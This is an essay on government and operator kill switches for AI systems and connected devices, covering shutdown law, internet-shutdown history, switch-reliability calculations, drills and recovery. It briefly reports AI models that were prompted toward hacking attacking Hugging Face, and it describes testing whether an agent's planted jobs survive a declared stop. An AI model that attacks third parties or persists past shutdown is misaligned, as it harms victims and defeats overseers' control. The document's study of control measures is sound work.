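In the United States, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. The president can close wired communications facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, and that power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. The owner of a facility that the government takes over can claim compensation. Lawyers disagree about how far a law written for telegraph lines and radio masts applies to the internet, and applying it to an AI model would be a stretch.

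A newer procedure, SOP 303, covers mobile networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels, in case someone used a phone to set off a bomb. They gave phone companies and the public no warning, which caused confusion. The federal government adopted SOP 303 the following year. A state or federal security official sends a request to a coordinating centre in the Department of Homeland Security, which asks a set of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary and then contacts the phone companies. The shutdown can cover a single tunnel or a whole metropolitan area, and a similar process is used to restore service.

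Sending every request through one office makes a hoax less likely, much as checking signatures does for commands sent to devices. But the questions are secret, so the public can't judge whether they are strict enough. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued to see the procedure, but in 2015 a federal appeals court largely sided with the government, which argued that publishing it could endanger people.

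In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's train operator, cut off mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest against a police shooting. It didn't use SOP 303 or need to ask a phone company, because it owned the equipment. California responded in 2013 with a law that generally requires a court order before a public body interrupts communications. In an extreme emergency the body can act first, but it has to go to a judge within hours. That law is a good model for AI shutdowns, because it lets an agency act quickly but still requires it to go to a judge soon afterward.

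European law relies more on removing products from sale. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main rules apply from December 2027, national authorities will be able to order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a connected product that poses a significant cybersecurity risk. In exceptional cases the European Commission will be able to act for the whole EU. A withdrawal stops further sales and a recall asks owners to return the product, but neither switches off devices already in use.

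Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can hold talks with the provider before making a request, so the procedure is better suited to a model with a lasting flaw than to an agent that is already attacking someone.

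Lithuania, by contrast, passed a law in November 2024 that bars manufacturers from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kW. The law has applied to new installations since May 2025, and existing ones had another year to comply. The owner of a single plant can fit a separate control system fairly easily. Home inverters are exempt because each is far below the limit, even though one manufacturer may control a great many of them. A limit based on the total capacity each manufacturer can control remotely would cover that risk better.

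### The case against a government switch

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Lieu's bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident in which a system did what it was told. His description of the incident is only half right, because OpenAI had prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking but hadn't told them to hack Hugging Face.

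Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop an intrusion quickly, and the timing of the Hugging Face attack supports him. A shutdown power is more useful when an incident lasts for days, or when a company knows about a problem and refuses to act.

He worries that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety, and that American developers would fall behind Chinese ones because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Any safety standard carries the first risk, though even a low minimum may be an improvement for companies that have no working switch. As for Chinese developers, the bill doesn't exempt foreign companies, so it could in principle cover a large Chinese service sold to Americans, but an order against a data centre in China would be harder to enforce.

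Supporters reply that control helps the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster. He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. He may be right, but then companies already have a commercial reason to build a switch, and his argument doesn't explain why the government should be able to use it. The better argument for a government power is that the harm may fall on parties such as Hugging Face that have no contract with the developer.

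Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut these systems down. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and voters who want companies to have an off switch may not want the Department of Homeland Security to control it.

Thierer's strongest objection is about free speech. American courts are very suspicious of orders that block speech before it happens, and shutting down a popular AI model would stop its users from writing and reading with it. Whether a model's output counts as protected speech is unsettled. An order against an agent that is breaking into computers should be fairly easy to defend, because it targets conduct rather than speech.

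One clause of Lieu's bill would be much harder to defend. It would require companies to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service, and it would let the Secretary order such suspensions once a covered incident has occurred. Terms of service often ban a great deal of legal speech, so an official could try to use an unrelated incident to silence critics. The proportionality rule ought to prevent this, but deleting the words "terms of service" would be easier.

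In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier call it "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The proposals differ on who would use them, naming the company, Homeland Security, Commerce or a state. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if officials use it too readily or without clear standards.

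In 2010, US senators proposed a law, soon known as the "internet kill switch", that would have given the president broad power to impose emergency measures on important networks for up to 30 days at a time. Congress dropped it, partly because of fears about free speech and about creating a single point of failure.

### How internet shutdowns spread

Other countries did give officials power over the internet, and many later used it for much smaller problems. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off internet access in nearly the whole country for about five days during mass protests. Vodafone, one of the companies that obeyed, said Egyptian law entitled the authorities to give the order. Since then Iraq, Syria and Algeria have cut internet access to stop students from cheating in exams.

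Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted at least 75 internet shutdowns worldwide in 2016 and 296 in 2024. Some of this fourfold rise reflects better monitoring, but it is probably too large for monitoring alone to explain. Many of the recent cases come from wars and military coups, where the wording of a law hardly matters.

India is the most useful example for anyone drafting a law, because it is a democracy with independent courts and tried to add safeguards. Rules issued in 2017 required a senior official to sign each shutdown order and a committee made up entirely of civil servants to review it within five working days. Officials continued to order shutdowns in response to protests and rumours, and in 2021 the state of Rajasthan cut mobile internet during an exam for teachers.

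In August 2019 India's government cut off internet access in Kashmir. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that indefinite shutdowns were illegal and that officials had to publish their orders. Later that year the government limited each order to 15 days. But officials could issue a new order when the old one ran out, and Kashmir didn't get fast mobile internet back until February 2021, 18 months after losing it. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee found that the national government didn't keep records of the shutdowns that states had ordered.

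AI shutdowns may not spread the way internet shutdowns have. An order against one model leaves people with other models and the rest of the internet, and a large AI company can afford better lawyers to challenge an order than a Kashmiri shopkeeper can. Governments would be more tempted to order shutdowns if a few models became the main way people got their news.

India's experience also suggests that an expiry date isn't enough if the same officials can renew an order indefinitely. A law could let the department issue the first seven-day order by itself, require a judge to approve the second, and require a vote in Congress for anything longer than a month.

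## Testing the switch and bringing devices back

A shutdown order fails if the kill switch is broken, and a switch that nobody uses can stay broken for years. A software update may have removed the stop command, or the only employee who knew the procedure may have left. Nobody notices because the devices keep running as before.

### The chance that a switch fails when someone needs it

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants have a measure for this, the average probability of failure on demand. Suppose a switch develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year, and somebody tests it every T years and repairs any fault at once. A fault is about equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The chance that the switch is broken when an emergency comes is therefore about

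λT ÷ 2.

With λ = 0.02 per year, or one fault every 50 years, yearly tests give an average probability of failure on demand of 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%. Monthly tests give 0.02 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.08%. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also describe this measure as the average share of time that a safety system is out of action. With yearly tests, that is about three and a half days a year.

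IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), listed in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024). The last column applies the formula to λ = 0.02.

| Level | Chance of failure in an emergency | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 to 10 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 5 weeks to 1 year |
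| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 4 days to 5 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 9 hours to 4 days |

Yearly tests put this switch on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and monthly tests put it in SIL 3. But a manufacturer can't claim a level based on this number alone, because the standard also sets requirements for system design and software development.

The formula assumes that faults appear at a steady rate, repairs take almost no time and emergencies are rare. According to HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the formula suits systems that face an emergency at most once a year and at most twice as often as they are tested.

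It also assumes that a test finds every hidden fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test can be impractical or even dangerous. The 61508 Association gives an example in which valves close when the pressure in a plant gets too high. The valve test includes closing the valve and timing it but not checking for internal leaks, which account for 15% of valve failures. Allowing for the faults that tests miss across the whole system raises the calculated chance of failure from 1 in 717 to 1 in 295.

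The effect on a remote switch can be larger. If a test finds a share c of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until someone replaces the device after T<sub>2</sub> years, the chance becomes

λ × (cT ÷ 2 + (1 − c)T<sub>2</sub> ÷ 2).

If each test finds 85% of faults (c = 0.85) and a device lasts ten years, the risk is 2.35% with yearly tests and 1.57% with monthly tests. Testing twelve times as often therefore removes only a third of the risk. A yearly test that finds 99% of faults lowers it to 1.09%. An operator should therefore make tests more thorough before making them more frequent, for example by checking that the power is really off instead of accepting the device's reply that it has stopped.

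Shared faults are another problem. If each device in a fleet of a million has a 0.08% chance of having a broken switch, about 800 switches are broken at any time, which is tolerable in most emergencies, but a lost signing key breaks the switch on every device. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example of a system with three identical parts that works as long as any two do. If a tenth of the faults affect all three parts at once, those shared faults account for about 87% of the system's chance of failure. Because devices share keys and servers, it makes sense to test these every month even if most devices are tested only once a year.

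Software doesn't fit the formula well because it doesn't wear out between tests. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats the chance that software fails on demand as constant, however many demands there are. Testing the same version more often doesn't lower that chance, but it helps estimate it. If a stop command failed 1% of the time, 300 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049).

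### A test programme

| Test | How to do it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signing ceremony, in which the keyholders approve an order | Call the keyholders without warning and have them sign an order for one test device | Whether ordinary devices would obey |
| Small live stop | Stop a random sample of every model and software version | Whether the servers could cope with an order to the whole fleet |
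| Lost contact | Block a sample's connection and wait for its permission to expire | What a device would do under an intruder's control |
| Share and speed | Record how many devices stop, and when, with equipment separate from the devices | Whether they would also stop on a worse day, such as during a blackout |
| Roll call | List every device that hasn't answered for a month | Whether a silent device is unplugged, sold, broken or hacked |

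Sampling from every model matters because a purely random sample can miss a rare one. If a model makes up 0.1% of the fleet, a random sample of 300 devices misses it about 74% of the time (0.999<sup>300</sup>).

The operator should also count silent devices as failures until someone finds out why they didn't reply. If it sends a shutdown order to 1,000 devices, 900 reply and 891 of those stop, the success rate is 99% among the devices that replied but about 89% across the fleet. Hacked devices are more likely than others to be among the 100 that didn't reply.

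To find out whether the switch would work against an intruder, the manufacturer needs to test it on a few laboratory devices running software written to ignore commands and report false readings. Tests on healthy devices cannot show this. A company that uses AI agents can run a similar test by having a colleague plant a harmless scheduled job on an outside server. If the job still runs after the team declares the agent stopped, the shutdown was incomplete.

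### Drills on rooftop solar

South Australia has required a remote off switch on new rooftop solar since September 2020 and tests it on a large scale. SA Power Networks, the state's electricity distributor, planned to turn down the panels of about 100,000 customers for less than an hour on 19 August 2025, according to its *Annual Smarter Homes Solar Curtailment Test*. It wanted to check that the systems complied, the outside companies sending the commands could respond quickly, and everything reconnected smoothly. It scheduled a drill of the same size for 25 August 2026, according to PV Tech's *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia*.

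SA Power Networks' *Testing our capacity to respond to a system security emergency* describes an earlier surprise drill with about 40,000 customers. The distributor told installers only on the morning of the drill. Customers lost an average of 1.5 kWh each, worth 9 cents if they would have exported it or 83 cents if they would have used it themselves. In total, the drill cost them between $3,600 and $33,200, which is cheap for testing a measure meant to prevent a statewide blackout.

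The distributor reported that responses were improving every year and that it could rely on the switch. It also said that some systems had stopped or reconnected too slowly, or hadn't stopped at all, but it didn't give percentages, so outsiders can't judge whether its confidence is justified. The drills took place on days of moderate sun to limit customers' losses, but a real emergency is likely to come when the panels are producing far more.

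South Australia has also used the switch outside tests. On a Sunday in March 2021, when electricity demand was close to a record low, the authorities switched off more than 10,000 rooftop systems and almost 30 MW of large solar farms, a total of 67 MW, according to pv magazine's *South Australian rooftop solar switched off in search for stability* (2021). In November 2022, a storm cut the state off from the national grid, and SA Power Networks says the switch helped keep supply stable.

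A separate meter can check whether solar panels have shut down. AEMO's *Smart Meter Backstop Mechanism Capability Trial* (2022) describes remote disconnections through smart meters at 17 commercial sites. The trial tested people as well as equipment, because AEMO gave spoken instructions to the distributors, who passed them to the companies that operate the meters. In another part of the trial, an average of 96% of meter readings arrived before the next five-minute interval began, fast enough to monitor a shutdown as it happens. AEMO concluded that the meter could also act as a last-resort switch if intruders took over the inverters' cloud services.

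Official requirements range from a single check to a yearly one. New South Wales requires installers to test on site that a new system can communicate with the distributor's server and is ready to respond to it. This test catches bad installations, but not connections lost later, such as when a householder changes the Wi-Fi password. Germany has a yearly "controllability check", in which grid operators pass their results to the operator of the network above theirs. That operator must check whether the results are plausible, and the transmission companies report to the regulator and the ministry by 30 November, according to *Guidelines Contrabillity Check in accordance with § 12 para. 2 d EnWG*. This independent check is useful because the upstream operator has to deal with the surplus electricity if the results are wrong. California is also considering independent checks of AI kill switches.

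### False alarms across a million devices

A switch that works perfectly can still stop the wrong devices. Suppose a company has a million devices, an intruder controls 100 of them, and the company wants to stop hacked devices automatically. It uses the detector from *Closing the Loop*, with its false-alarm rate of 2.92% per score. The detector also correctly flagged 97.46% of scores during attacks, so in a single minute it would flag

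999,900 × 0.0292 ≈ 29,200 healthy devices

and

100 × 0.9746 ≈ 97 hacked ones.

Although the detector is fairly accurate, only about one flagged device in 300 would actually be hacked, because healthy devices outnumber hacked ones by 10,000 to one.

Even if the company stopped devices only after three bad scores in a row, it would stop about 36,000 healthy devices a day to catch the 100 hacked ones, assuming the errors were independent. That is worthwhile only if stopping a healthy device does at most 1/360 as much harm as leaving a hacked one running until a person can check it. This could be true of a room sensor that an intruder is using to attack a hospital, but it is unlikely to be true of a lift.

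On the same assumption, requiring five bad scores in a row would reduce the false stops to about 30 a day. But the scores overlap, so one unusual minute can cause four bad scores in a row, and all four errors in the researchers' test could have come from a single minute. If they did, a healthy device would trigger the three-score rule about ten times a day.

One odd minute can't trigger a five-score rule, but the rule would have missed at least three of the 24 test attacks. This is because each two-minute attack affected at most five scores, and in three attacks the detector missed the first of those scores. Many real attacks last longer, so five scores may be the better choice, but the company should first run the detector for a few months without letting it stop anything.

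A daily cap on automatic stops limits the harm, but false alarms use up the cap too. At 36,000 false alarms a day, a cap of 1,000 would last 40 minutes, and the trigger could not stop any devices in a real attack for the rest of the day.

### Bringing devices back

Recovery usually takes far longer than the shutdown. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing at startup before they could download a repair. Technicians had to restart them one by one in a special mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some companies had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows sensors were back online after six days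 and about 99% after ten.

That was an accident, so the owners could trust the computers again as soon as they started. After an intrusion there is more to do, and the order matters:

1. Copy the evidence before restarting anything, because a restart can erase malware such as Mirai. Nobody can copy a million devices, so investigators should take a sample of each model and any device that behaved unusually.
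2. Install clean software and have protected hardware prove which version is running, as CIDER does.
3. Have the device generate a new key, and issue a new certificate for it. If this happens before the cleaning, the intruder gets the new key as well.
4. Reconnect a small batch and watch it. In the Mirai experiments, reconnected devices caught the malware again in under 50 minutes on average, so a day is a reasonable wait.
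5. Reconnect the rest in stages.

Reinstating the old certificate, as *Closing the Loop* allows, would be riskier after a break-in, because anyone who copied the old key could use it too. The system in that paper keeps its records of logins, disconnections and other decisions together, so an investigator can reconstruct a timeline for each device. Those records should be on a separate server, where wiping the devices can't destroy them.

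Staggering the devices' return keeps them from overloading the servers. If a million devices try to log in when the service reopens, and each tries again every 30 seconds, they will send about 33,000 requests a second. A server that can handle 500 might complete hardly any logins, because it would spend its time on requests that the devices had already abandoned. If each device instead waits for a random time of up to two hours, the server receives about 140 requests a second, which it can easily handle. A device should also wait longer after each failed attempt. The manufacturer has to build in these delays before the shutdown, since it can't send new instructions to devices that aren't connected.

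Devices that use or generate a lot of electricity also have to return gradually to protect the grid. In South Australia's drills, the solar systems ramp back up to full power. AEMO warns that inverters controlled over home Wi-Fi seem to reconnect with a delay, which could make it harder to restart the grid after a blackout, when operators need steady demand.

Some devices won't reconnect for months, because they are in a drawer or a closed holiday home. The operator should keep their old certificates blocked and send the devices to a recovery server when they reconnect, since they may still be running the intruder's software.
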